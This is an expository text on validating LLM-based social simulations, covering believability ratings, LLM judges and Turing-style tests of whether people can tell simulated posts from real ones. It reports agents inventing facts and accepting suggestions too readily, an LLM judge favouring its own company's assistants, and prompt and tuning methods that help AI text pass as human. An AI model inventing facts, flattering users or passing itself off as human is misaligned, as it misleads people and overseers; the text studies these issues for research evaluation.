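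- self-knowledge, such as a request to describe a typical weekday
- memory, such as who is running for mayor
- plans, such as what the agent will be doing at 10 am the next day
- reactions, such as what the agent would do if breakfast were burning
- reflection, such as which recent acquaintance the agent would like to spend time with, and why

The evaluators were 100 people recruited through Prolific, a website that finds participants for studies. Each evaluator watched a replay of one agent's life in the town and could look up everything in its memory. The evaluator then saw one question from each area and ranked five answers to it from most to least believable. One answer came from the full program and three came from reduced versions of it. A crowdworker (a paid online worker) wrote the fifth in the agent's voice after watching the same replay and inspecting the same memory.

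| Source of the answer | Memory it could draw on | Believability rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full program | Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| No reflections | Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| No reflections or plans | Observations | 25.64 |
| Crowdworker | The replay and the agent's memory | 22.95 |
| No memory | None | 21.21 |

Reflections are an agent's stored conclusions. The reduced versions all answered from memories that the full program had built up. Park and colleagues think this understates the differences between versions, because a version without plans would have had different experiences over the two days.

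The ratings come from TrueSkill, a system that the games network Xbox Live uses to rate players. It treats each ranking as the result of a game between five players, and two players with equal ratings should each beat the other about half the time. With TrueSkill's standard settings, the ratings in the table imply that the full program's answer would beat the answer from the version without reflections about 69 per cent of the time, and the crowdworker's answer about 88 per cent of the time.

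Park and colleagues tested the raw ranks with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks whether several groups of ranks could plausibly come from the same distribution, and got a statistic of 150.29 (p < 0.001). Dunn tests, which compare the groups two at a time, found a significant difference between every pair except the crowdworkers and the version without memory. The Kruskal-Wallis test assumes that different people supplied each group of ranks, but here every evaluator ranked all five answers. The Friedman test suits that design better. It would give a statistic of about 120 if each evaluator contributed one complete ranking, so the overall difference would still be significant.

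Park and colleagues report that the full program scored eight standard deviations above the version without memory. This figure is misleading because TrueSkill's standard deviation measures uncertainty about a rating and shrinks as more evaluators take part, so the figure reflects how certain the difference is more than how large it is. The implied win rate, about 93 per cent, is a better measure of its size. All the interviews also followed a single two-day run.

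### What reading the agents' behaviour revealed

A ranking does not show why one answer is better than another or what is wrong with the top-ranked one. In the Smallville study, the first author also read the answers and sorted them by theme. The full program, which the evaluators had ranked highest, still had several kinds of fault.

Some errors happened because the program failed to retrieve the right memory. An agent named Tom was unsure whether there would be a Valentine's Day party, but was certain that he had to discuss the local election with the host, Isabella, if there was one. The program had retrieved his plan to talk at the party but not the conversation in which he heard about it. In other cases, agents embellished what they knew. Isabella correctly said that Sam was running for mayor, then added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko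 confused her neighbour, an economist called Adam Smith, with the author of *Wealth of Nations*.

Isabella's answer is the most instructive because it is believable. Only someone who searches her memory can discover that she invented the announcement. Park and colleagues did this kind of tracing when they measured how news spread through the town. At the start, only Isabella knew about her party and only Sam knew that he was a candidate. After two days, 13 agents knew about the party and 8 about the candidacy. For every agent that said it knew, the researchers found the conversation in which it had learned the news. They checked 453 answers about which other agents an agent knew in the same way, and found that six were invented.

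Isabella's invitation reached twelve agents, and five came to the party. When the researchers interviewed the other seven, three cited other commitments and four expressed interest but had made no plan to go. These interviews show a limit of the method, since an agent's account of its intentions is more text from the language model. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked models how the people they were playing would behave and then observed the role-play. The models' stated beliefs were systematically inconsistent with their behaviour.

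People also say they are interested in parties they never attend, so a gap between what an agent says and what it does is a bad sign only if it differs from the human gap. *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) proposes a test along these lines. It uses a short survey to find an agent's preference on a topic and its openness to other views. It then uses a model of human behaviour to predict how far a person with the same preference and openness should agree with others in conversation, and compares the prediction with what the agent does.

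Further faults in Smallville appeared only over the two days. As agents learned about more places, some began having lunch in the bar, which the designers had meant for evenings. Some walked into an occupied bathroom in the college dormitory, apparently because dormitory bathrooms usually have room for several people. Others entered shops after closing time. Mei greeted her husband formally and ended by telling him how good it had been to talk. Isabella accepted almost every suggestion for her party, including a Shakespeare reading, and later said she was very interested in literature, though she had not been before.

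A rater would probably accept any one of these lunches or Isabella's conversations, because the fault lies in the pattern across them. Reading for patterns also led Park and colleagues to possible causes and remedies. They thought that describing the room as a "one-person bathroom" would probably keep agents from walking in on each other, and they linked the politeness and compliance to the way developers train language models to follow instructions. For the forum, a habit like Isabella's would be serious, because quarrels would die down too easily if agents adopted one another's opinions so readily. But a reading by one person, without a second coder, shows that these faults occur and gives little evidence of how often.

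### How to build a rating study

The designer of a rating study first has to decide what raters see. Evaluators in Smallville could review an agent's whole life, but many studies provide only a transcript. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), people with at least two years' experience in service industries rated 200 conversations with simulated customers who were making complaints. They scored overall realism (which averaged 4.12 out of 5), faithfulness to the persona, whether the customer's replies responded to what the assistant had said, and whether the customer ended the conversation at a sensible point. Separate scores help to locate a fault that a single score would hide.

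Specific questions can direct raters' attention to known weaknesses. *Sentipolis* (2026) instructs an LLM judge to check whether an agent confuses its identity with someone else's, repeats others' words for no reason or is overly polite, and a person could use the same instructions equally well. Raters with a checklist may overlook whatever is not on it, so it is sensible to add an open question at the end.

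Raters should not know which version of a program produced an answer, or whether a person wrote it, because they may mark down answers they think are artificial. The answers should also appear in random order, so that their position does not bias the ratings. *Simulating Human Behavior with the Psychological-mechanism Agent* (2025) recruited raters from the researchers' laboratory and kept the three whose ratings were most consistent. This makes the results look more reliable but discards evidence of how much people in general would disagree.

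Researchers commonly measure agreement between two raters with Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose that two raters label 100 forum replies as believable or not. They both accept 70 and both reject 10, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80 per cent of the replies. But each rater accepts 80 of the 100, so by chance they would both accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent and both reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. Expected agreement is 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375, which is modest. If both had accepted 40 and rejected 40, with the same 20 disagreements, chance agreement would be 0.50 and kappa would be 0.60.

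This is a practical problem with fluent agents, because when raters accept nearly everything, their percentage of agreement will be high even if they rarely agree about which replies are bad. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle more than two raters and ordered scales. It is also 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Raters generally agree more when they compare answers than when they score them one by one. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets* (2023) had crowdworkers assess students' short answers. Agreement (alpha) rose from 0.66 when they sorted answers into categories to 0.80 when they compared them, and accuracy rose from 73 to 86 per cent. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) also found comparisons of image captions more consistent than direct ratings. Comparing can also be faster. In *JudgmentBench*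 (2026), the median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for scoring against a list of criteria. But the annotators agreed with the majority of their colleagues on only 66.2 per cent of comparisons, where guessing would give about half.

These studies concern answers and captions, whose quality is easier to define than the credibility of a person's behaviour. Comparisons should still have the same advantage for agents, because they remove differences in how raters use a scale, such as when one gives a 4 and another gives a 3 to the same behaviour. However, comparisons don't show how credible the agents are in absolute terms, since someone who ranks five agents has to put one first even if none of them behaves credibly.

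### What believability ratings leave out

*Generative Agents* measures believability only by comparison. TrueSkill ratings depend on which condition beats which, so the five conditions could have received the same ratings whether all of them were believable or none were. Crowdworkers' answers provided a point of reference, but the crowdworkers were playing a character whose life they had just watched on a screen. Park and colleagues say that these answers represent a basic level of competence, not the best that people could do. One of the researchers had to replace four of the 25 sets because they were incoherent or out of character. The agents' higher rating therefore shows that they answered more believably in character than the crowdworkers did, but not that they behaved as real inhabitants of a town would.

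Another objection is that fluent writing raises ratings. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* uses the term "Fluency Fallacy" for evaluators' failure to tell sound decisions from unsound ones when both come with articulate explanations. It proposes measuring this with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sound decision gets a higher plausibility rating than a randomly chosen unsound one. An AUC of 1 would mean that raters always tell them apart, 0.5 that they do no better than chance, and anything lower that unsound decisions tend to get the higher ratings. The paper doesn't report a measurement, and the method works only where someone can establish which decisions are unsound, for example because an agent spent money it did not have.

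Studies in which people rated models' answers to questions provide evidence of the bias itself. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that overall preference scores under-represented factual errors. In *Style Over Substance* (2023), crowdworkers did little fact-checking and experts did more, while both people and LLM judges tended to favour longer answers. These studies used old models, but the way people rate answers has presumably not changed much.

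Fluency cannot explain the whole Smallville result, though. The four versions of the program used the same language model and would have written about equally well, yet evaluators ranked the version without memory last, so they were evidently responding to the information the agents had. Fluency could have affected the comparison with crowdworkers, because the source of the prose changed as well.

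*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* recommends removing agents' explanations and showing raters only actions such as movements, votes and transfers of money. On the forum, raters could see who posted, when, and whether each agent came back after a warning. This would guard against raters being swayed by good prose, but it would also remove the sulky reply, and most of what people do on a forum is write.

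Raters also usually know nothing about the person portrayed. Isabella is fictional, so credibility is the only standard available for judging her behaviour. But the forum's agents represent real members, and a stranger may find an agent's apology credible without knowing that the member has never apologised for anything. Larooij and Törnberg argue that operational validity would often require agents to act as the people they simulate would, and that consistency with a written persona is not enough. Checking this would require data on those people in the situation being modelled, which is expensive to collect and raises ethical questions. Larooij and Törnberg also object to using crowdworkers in general, citing poor data quality and the workers' widespread use of language models.

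### Replacing the raters with language models

Many researchers now use an LLM judge, a language model that rates simulated behaviour in place of a person. *Towards a Design Guideline for RPA Evaluation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 122 papers on role-playing agents, notes that human ratings offer deep insight into a character, whereas LLM judges are fast and cheap but may not agree with people. *CityReal* (2026), a simulation of city life, used GPT-5 to score how human the outputs seemed, with 20,000 outputs for each method it compared. At a minute per output, a person would need more than 330 hours to rate each method.

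Larooij and Törnberg call the use of LLMs to judge LLM agents "self-evidently problematic" because it is circular. If the model that writes the behaviour and the model that judges it have similar training, they may share the same mistaken idea of what people are like. The judge would then approve the faults that a human rater ought to catch. Larooij and Törnberg also argue that if LLM judges were as good as people, this would count against human judges more than in favour of LLMs. That argument is too hasty. It depends on human judgement being poor at this task, but people who read the Smallville agents' behaviour carefully, with an agent's memory open beside them, found many faults.

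This circularity can be partly measured. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that language models favour text written by language models. The research assistants who served as human judges preferred human-written product descriptions to GPT-4's by 138 choices to 59, but preferred GPT-4's descriptions of research papers by 167 to 88. A judge that consistently favoured machine text would therefore agree with people about some kinds of text and disagree about others.

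Studies that compare LLM judges with human raters often find good agreement. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), a study of role-playing agents, GPT-5.1's scores correlated at 0.82 and 0.84 with those of two human annotators, whose scores correlated at 0.88 with each other. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that its LLM judge gave exactly the same score as a human annotator, who was one of the researchers, in 64 per cent of dialogue ratings and came within one point, on a five-point scale, in 94 per cent. A judge that gave everything a 4 would be within one point of every human 3, 4 and 5, so the second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that people and LLM judges agree more on the order of scores than on their level, and recommends adjusting the judge's scores to a human baseline.

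LLM judges do worse on harder tests. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *PersonaEval* that a judge of role-play must at least be able to recognise who is speaking. They took two-turn exchanges from novels, screenplays and educational videos and asked models to pick the second speaker from four or five candidates with similar descriptions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8 per cent of the time, compared with 90.8 per cent for human participants. But the researchers had discarded every case in which Qwen-max's confidence in the right answer was above 50 per cent. This left cases that are hard for language models, so the gap is wider than it would be on ordinary dialogue. The models also date from mid-2025.

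Newer models still struggle to judge subtle cases. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) had models score whether a reply fitted a personality. When the mismatched personality was the opposite of the right one, such as disagreeable instead of agreeable, GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.99, meaning it almost always gave the matching pair the higher score. In harder cases, where the mismatch involved a different trait, such as extraverted instead of agreeable, its AUC fell to 0.78. Some of that fall may be unavoidable, because an extraverted reply can also be agreeable. Li, Wei and colleagues improved smaller judges by asking separately about the speaker's aim, attitude to the other person, and style of language. In the harder cases, this raised the AUC of Qwen, an open model, from 0.69 to 0.76.

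### GATSim: a language model chooses between agents and people

Liu, Li and Ma (2025) used an LLM judge to compare the agents in *GATSim*, a simulation of travel in a small town, with human role-players. The simulation's 70 agents plan their days, choose between driving and public transport, and learn from delays. Five human annotators each received ten situations from the simulation, 50 in all, with the agent's profile, memories and current traffic. Both the annotator and the agent wrote their reasoning and what they would do next. GPT-o1 then chose the more realistic of the two responses, shown in random order, or declared a tie.

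The judge preferred the agent in 23 cases and the human in 20, with 7 ties. The agents' advantage was not significant in a sign test (p = 0.380), and a Bayesian analysis gave a 92 per cent probability that they performed at least as well as the annotators. Liu, Li and Ma conclude that the agents' realism is comparable to that of humans. With only 43 decided cases, however, the data are compatible with the judge preferring agents anywhere from 39 to 67 per cent of the time.

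The researchers also checked that the judge's verdicts were not random (p = 0.002). A judge that always preferred the longer or more detailed response could also pass that check, so passing it is not evidence that the judge recognises realism. The study would have been much stronger if people had judged even some of the 50 pairs. The human benchmark was also weak, because the annotators were playing assigned roles and often struggled with the amount of information in each situation. Liu, Li and Ma acknowledge that they did not compare the agents with anyone's actual travel, and suggest combining automated judgement with expert judgement.

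Their own reading of the agents' output is more revealing than the judge's verdicts. On the first day of the simulation, one agent reflected that an avenue had been "consistently congested" in the mornings, although the agent had never travelled on it. Another planned lunch for seven in the evening. Parents failed to agree on who would collect a child from school, or agreed and then changed their plans without telling each other. Agents rarely turned down a proposal from a friend or relative, like Isabella in Smallville. A judge comparing two short responses would find the remark about congestion sensible, and would not see the missed school run in either response, because it involves two agents and takes most of a day to happen.

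### GAUGE: agreement with people and agreement with the facts

An LLM judge might reproduce human ratings almost perfectly and still be a poor guide if those ratings do not measure what matters. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) tested for this in customer service, using a language model to play customers in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The study tried 25 versions of the assistant, based on 14 models from six providers, and used a mostly automatic check of the shop's or airline's records to establish whether each task had succeeded.

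Three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing the outcomes or which assistant they were reading. They agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.79). Two LLM judges agreed with these raters about as well as the raters agreed among themselves, with correlations of 0.85 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.83 for GPT-5.5. This met the usual standard for validating LLM judges.

But the human ratings were almost unrelated to whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant had failed in 23 of the 40 conversations that raters found satisfactory (57.5 per cent), nearly the same as the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3 per cent). A conversation that broke off mid-task received 4.6 out of 7, the highest human rating of any deliberately impaired version.

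A judge given more information did better. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 two roles across all of the roughly 3,700 conversations, in which 40.2 per cent of tasks failed.

| Rater | What the rater could see | Failures among conversations rated satisfactory | Failures among all conversations in the set | AUC for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | The conversation, without the outcome | 57.5% | 57.3% | 0.44 |
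| LLM judge as a shopper | The conversation, without the task or the assistant's actions in the company's system | 32.7% | 40.2% | 0.49 |
| LLM judge as a supervisor | The conversation, the customer's goal and the assistant's actions | 20.0% | 40.2% | 0.73 |

Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that a judge's access to evidence matters more than its ability. That is plausible, but judges in the two roles were also asked different questions. The shopper rated how the conversation felt, whereas the supervisor first considered whether the assistant had followed policy and solved the problem. The study therefore can't separate the effect of seeing more evidence from the effect of being asked different questions.

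It also has only three human raters, and its 40 satisfactory conversations leave a margin of roughly 15 percentage points either way. It measures satisfaction with an assistant, which is not the same as the believability of a simulated person, but the logic still applies. Raters who see only a warned agent's reply can agree with one another, and an LLM judge can agree with them, even if real members don't respond to warnings that way. A judge that matches human believability ratings can replace the raters, but showing that the ratings track real behaviour requires evidence from real behaviour.

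Averaged over many conversations, the supervisor's ratings put the 25 assistants in nearly the same order as their actual success rates (a correlation of 0.94). But when two assistants' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the judge preferred the worse one 31 per cent of the time. Averaging the scores of four judges did not help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Relative to GPT-5.5, the Claude judge also favoured Claude assistants over other companies' assistants by about 0.75 points out of 7.

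A researcher tuning the forum's agents would meet both problems. After ruling out the obviously bad prompts, they would have to choose between similar versions, where an LLM judge is least dependable. The judge may well also come from the same company as the model that writes the agents' posts. Using a judge from a different company would reduce the bias, but a person would still have to read the threads to decide the close calls.

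## Indistinguishability: testing whether people can tell simulated behaviour from real

A researcher can show readers a simulated thread next to a real one from the forum's records and ask which is real. If they choose correctly no more often than they would by guessing, those readers cannot tell the simulated threads from the real ones. This test has a fixed baseline, since a guesser would be right half the time, whereas believability ratings only show that one program did better than another.

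The idea comes from the mathematician Alan Turing, who in 1950 imagined an interrogator exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine and trying to work out which was the person. Anyone who uses such a test to validate a simulation relies on an argument with three premises:

1. Judges cannot tell the simulated behaviour from the real behaviour.
2. If judges cannot tell them apart, they do not differ in any way that matters for the simulation's purpose.
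3. If they do not differ in any way that matters, the simulation is valid for that purpose.

### Picking out the real thread

*Social Simulacra* (Park and others, 2022) applied such a test to simulated discussions a year before Smallville. Its program, SimReddit, fills a planned online community with invented posts so that the designer can see what might go wrong. The designer supplies the community's purpose, its rules and about ten personas, and GPT-3 generates a thousand more personas and their threads.

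SimReddit imitated 50 real Reddit communities, all created after GPT-3's release so that the model could not have memorised them. Judges first browsed the real community, then saw a real thread and a synthetic one and chose the one they thought was real. Each of the 200 judges made 100 such choices. The judges were in four groups, and each group saw synthetic threads from a different source.

| Source of the synthetic threads | How often judges chose wrongly |
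|---|---|
| SimReddit | 41% |
| SimReddit without personas | 34% |
| Crowdworkers imitating the community | 32% |
| SimReddit without the community's purpose and rules | 21% |

Someone guessing at random would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The paper correctly concludes that judges often could not tell SimReddit's threads from real ones, but as a group they did better than chance. The error rates of the 50 judges who saw SimReddit's threads had a standard deviation of 10 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average error rate is about 38 to 44 per cent. Less tired judges might have done even better, because 100 choices took about an hour. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that people's accuracy in judging news articles declined after about 30 judgements in a row.

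Judges identified the crowdworkers' threads as imitations more often than GPT-3's. The crowdworkers did not belong to the communities they were imitating, and ten strangers took turns adding comments to a shared document. The test therefore measures whether a thread looks as if it came from a particular community, and a human author can fail it. This suits a simulation, because its agents have to behave like members of one forum, not just like people in general.

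### The Collective Turing Test

Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, ran a similar experiment with newer models. They describe it as the first to use real Reddit conversations, because they believe crowdworkers wrote the comparison threads in *Social Simulacra*. In fact, every pair in *Social Simulacra* included a real Reddit thread, and the crowdworkers' threads were another set of imitations.

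Bouleimen and colleagues took Reddit posts from December 2023, on subjects such as food, sport and relationships, and their comments. They kept the structure of each conversation, including who replied to whom and the approximate length of each comment, and had a language model rewrite every comment. The models, GPT-4o and Meta's open model Llama 3 70B, had no personas, only instructions to write like a typical Reddit user, with some typos and few full stops, and without explicitly agreeing with others.

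Participants saw the two conversations side by side and chose the human one. After removing people who failed attention checks, Bouleimen and colleagues had 1,205 judgements from 203 participants, who were right 61 per cent of the time. If the judgements were independent, the standard error would be

√(0.61 × 0.39 / 1,205) ≈ 0.014

and the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from 58 to 64 per cent. They were not quite independent, because each participant made about six judgements and all the judgements concerned only 14 posts, or about 86 judgements per post. If judgements of the same post had a correlation of even 0.05, the design effect would be 5.25 and the interval would widen to between 55 and 67 per cent. Guessing would still be outside it.

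Participants were right 66 per cent of the time with GPT-4o and 56 per cent with Llama, which Bouleimen and colleagues call barely better than chance. Both figures can be made easier to interpret with a simple assumption, that a judge either recognises the human conversation or guesses. Half of the guesses will be right, so

share recognised = 2 × accuracy − 1

By this measure, participants recognised the human conversation in 22 per cent of all cases (32 per cent with GPT-4o and 12 per cent with Llama) and guessed in the rest.

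### Fifty per cent and thirty per cent

Bouleimen and colleagues also point out that participants chose wrongly 39 per cent of the time, which is above the 30 per cent they associate with passing the Turing test. The 30 per cent figure comes from Turing's forecast that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes, which he did not offer as a definition of indistinguishability.

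A 30 per cent threshold is very lenient for a test with two conversations. One of the two is always human, so a guesser is wrong half the time. By the formula above, judges who are wrong 30 per cent of the time recognise the human conversation in 40 per cent of cases and guess in the rest. The crowdworkers in *Social Simulacra* would pass, although judges detected them more often than they detected SimReddit.

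An equivalence test requires researchers to state a margin, the largest gap they will accept between the judges' accuracy and 50 per cent. A simulation passes if the gap plus 1.645 standard errors is below that margin. For the Collective Turing Test, this sum is 11 + 1.645 × 1.4, or about 13.3 points, even if we treat the judgements as independent. The 30 per cent threshold amounts to a margin of 20 points, which few researchers would defend if they had to state it. With a margin of 5 points and 1,000 independent judgements, a simulation would pass only if judges were right no more than about 52 per cent of the time, so Llama's conversations would fail.

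The result is still impressive, because two models with one short prompt and no personas produced conversations that most readers could not pick out as simulated most of the time. But the claim that judges could not tell the conversations apart is false for both models, and far from true for GPT-4o.

### What judges noticed, and how much they read

Bouleimen and colleagues found no overall effect of conversation length, although they had predicted that longer conversations would give judges more to go on. When they compared each length with a single comment, only conversations of eight comments were significantly easier to judge. Their regression implies that a typical participant identified the human conversation 49 per cent of the time when Llama had written one comment, 66 per cent when it had written eight, and 55 per cent when it had written sixteen. They suggest that participants may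 have lost focus in the longest threads. That seems plausible, since some people will skim sixteen comments, but one significant length is weak evidence for any particular relationship between length and accuracy.

Even sixteen comments are a tiny part of a thirty-day simulation. Several faults in Smallville appeared only when Park and colleagues followed agents for two days, so a judge who read one conversation would have missed them.

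Participants also explained how they had spotted the AI conversations. Bouleimen and colleagues analysed the answers of the 58 who had been right at least 80 per cent of the time. Of their explanations, 82.5 per cent mentioned style, 49.1 per cent content and 17.5 per cent format. These participants found the AI comments too polite and polished, short on slang and swearing, and lacking in personal stories. Some found them too long, although the models had been told how many words to write. Others noticed that the AI users agreed with one another too much, which the prompt was meant to prevent.

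Some of the 58 participants who reached 80 per cent were probably lucky. Someone who guesses six times has about an 11 per cent chance of being right at least five times, so if all 203 participants had guessed, around 22 would have reached 80 per cent. But 58 is far more than 22, and the faults these 58 participants mention match what other researchers have found by different means. The faults are also serious for the forum's operator, because agents that rarely swear or disagree are poor subjects for testing a rule about abuse.

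Researchers can ask judges for their reasons, which partly answers Liu and colleagues' objection that a yes or a no in a Turing-style test does not show what is missing from the imitation.

### Judges who look in the wrong place

Judges may fail to tell two things apart because the things don't differ, or because the judges are bad at noticing how they differ. *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021) was among the first papers to investigate this with modern language models. In the study, 780 crowdworkers each read five stories, news articles or recipes and rated how likely it was that a person had written them. Participants who saw texts by GPT-2 were right 57.9 per cent of the time, and those who saw texts by its successor GPT-3 were right 49.9 per cent.

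Participants' explanations suggest that this apparent indistinguishability is not real. Nearly twice as many comments were about form, such as grammar and spelling, as about content. Some participants took spelling mistakes as a sign of a machine and others as a sign of a person. Agreement between participants (Krippendorff's alpha) was close to zero. Many also underestimated the models and took any mention of family feeling as proof of a human author.

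Clark and colleagues then tried three short training methods. The best, which gave participants three practice texts with the answers explained, raised accuracy to 55 per cent and doubled the share of comments about content. The gain in accuracy was significant overall but not for stories, news or recipes separately. A few minutes of training evidently helps little. Clark and colleagues recommend asking whether a text is useful for some purpose instead of whether it seems human.

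Knowing the subject does not reliably help either. *LLM or Human?* lists several studies in which readers did little better than chance, in one of which they mistook personal pronouns for a sign of a human author. The systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) includes a test in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57 per cent of the AI-written academic passages and 64 per cent of the human ones. Loth and colleagues found that participants who claimed more expertise judged more accurately (a correlation of 0.35), but overall their 1,054 participants could not reliably tell AI news articles from human ones.

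Some people are very good at telling AI-written text from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, gave nine people articles of up to about 1,000 words, half of them written by language models. Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing. They identified 57 per cent of the AI articles but also labelled about 52 per cent of the human ones as AI, so they were close to guessing, though they were confident in their answers. The other five, who often used language models for writing or editing, identified 93 per cent of the AI articles and mislabelled about 4 per cent of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

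The five heavy ChatGPT users in Russell and colleagues' study had no special training, but they knew which words and sentence patterns language models overuse. One relied on signs of informality and so caught only 17 per cent of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro, but the majority vote made up for it. Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues make no claim about social media posts, which are shorter and sloppier than magazine articles. Even so, the study shows that whether people can tell AI text from human text often depends on which people the researchers ask. A simulation that passes with crowdworkers might fail with heavy users of ChatGPT.

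### Differences that only a classifier detects

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) replace the human judge entirely in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, because they regard human judgement as too imprecise for the task. Pagan had already worked on the Collective Turing Test, and Törnberg co-authored the review of validation methods.

They had nine open models write one-sentence replies to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, imitating particular users. They then trained a classifier built on BERT, an older language model used to classify text, to tell the models' replies from human messages. The classifier was right at least 85 per cent of the time on texts it had not seen, for every model and site.

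Pagan and colleagues tried to make the replies harder to detect. Adding a description of the user to the prompt had almost no effect. Showing the model ten of the user's earlier replies lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2 to 6 percentage points, and supplying relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Further training on human replies made some models' replies harder to detect and others' easier. Even after these changes, the classifier was right 70 to 80 per cent of the time.

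These figures set a lower limit on the total variation distance between the human and AI texts. With equal numbers of human and AI texts, a classifier that is right a share *a* of the time implies

total variation distance ≥ 2*a* − 1

so an accuracy of 70 to 80 per cent means that at least 40 to 60 per cent of the replies would have to change for the two collections to match. Some of that may be an artefact. The human messages were a random sample and not the real replies to the same posts, so the classifier could sometimes go by subject instead of style. The models were also small, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), though the one large model, Llama 3.1 70B, did no better than the small ones.

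This is compatible with the 61 per cent in the Collective Turing Test. The classifier learned from many labelled examples, while the human participants got no feedback on their answers. The generated text may differ from human writing in regular ways that most readers never learn to see.

#### Sounding human and saying what the person said

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close each reply was in meaning to the user's real reply, using the cosine similarity of embeddings. The median score was only about 0.2 to 0.3. They then had each model write 20 replies to every post and used two methods to choose one. The first picked the reply closest to the real one, and the other picked the reply that a second classifier rated most likely to pass as human.

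| Median similarity to the real reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with a persona, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Closest of 20 in meaning | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Most human-sounding of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The two methods chose the same reply only 5 to 10 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for random picks. Pagan and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between sounding human and saying what the person said.

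The evidence for a real trade-off is weaker than that. Choosing the closest of 20 replies is bound to raise the similarity, and it requires the real reply, which nobody has when simulating something new. The loss in the last row is small. Embedding scores also reflect topic more than meaning. The study has no human benchmark. We don't know how similar a user's reply would be if they answered the same post again on another day, so a score of 0.2 might be poor or about as good as a person could do.

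The distinction between sounding like a real person and doing what that person would do is well supported, and it is a problem for indistinguishability tests. Suppose a real member accepts an invitation to the forum's meet-up, but the agent modelled on that member writes "nah cant make it lol". A judge might well take the agent's reply for the real one because it sounds like a forum member, even though it gives the wrong answer. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* avoids this problem by comparing agents' output with what the same users went on to write.

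#### When a hidden difference matters

A defender of human judges can argue that a difference no reader notices can't matter much, and sometimes that is right. If the forum's agents ended every post with a full stop and members almost never did, a classifier would tell the two apart nearly every time, but the operator could ignore this difference.

But Pagan and colleagues also looked at which features distinguished the simulated replies from real ones. Before optimisation, toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model. Afterwards, average word length was the most useful, but toxicity became relatively more important on X and Reddit. An operator can probably disregard word length, but one who wants to reduce abuse cannot disregard a difference in toxicity, whether or not readers notice it in a single post.

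Software can also react to details that human readers overlook. If an automatic filter enforces the forum's rule, slight differences in wording may change which agents receive warnings. The agents are language models that read one another's posts, and they may respond to such details too.

Researchers could make the classifier's result more useful by restricting its input. For the forum, they might include only coded behaviour, such as whether a post is abusive, whether the target replies and whether the author comes back after a warning, and leave out spelling and punctuation. If the classifier can still separate agents from members, the operator needs to know about the difference.

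### More human than the humans

In the studies so far, judges read what others had written. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) let judges ask questions. An interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and after at most five minutes chose the one they thought was the person. The 284 participants, some students and the others recruited online, took part in 1,023 rounds. Some models received a persona prompt to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A later version lasted fifteen minutes and used GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

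| Machine | Chosen as the human, five minutes | Chosen as the human, fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without persona | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | not tested |

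Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. Any indistinguishability test should include a similar check, because if judges can't pick out an obviously bad imitation, their failure to pick out a good one is not evidence that it is realistic.

Jones and Bergen count a model as passing when interrogators do no better than chance at finding the human, which is a much stricter standard than fooling them 30 per cent of the time. GPT-4.5 passed easily, with interrogators choosing it as the human 73 per cent of the time. If they had been unable to tell it from a person, they would have chosen it about half the time, so they were responding to some difference. Reversing their answers would have identified the machine with 73 per cent accuracy.

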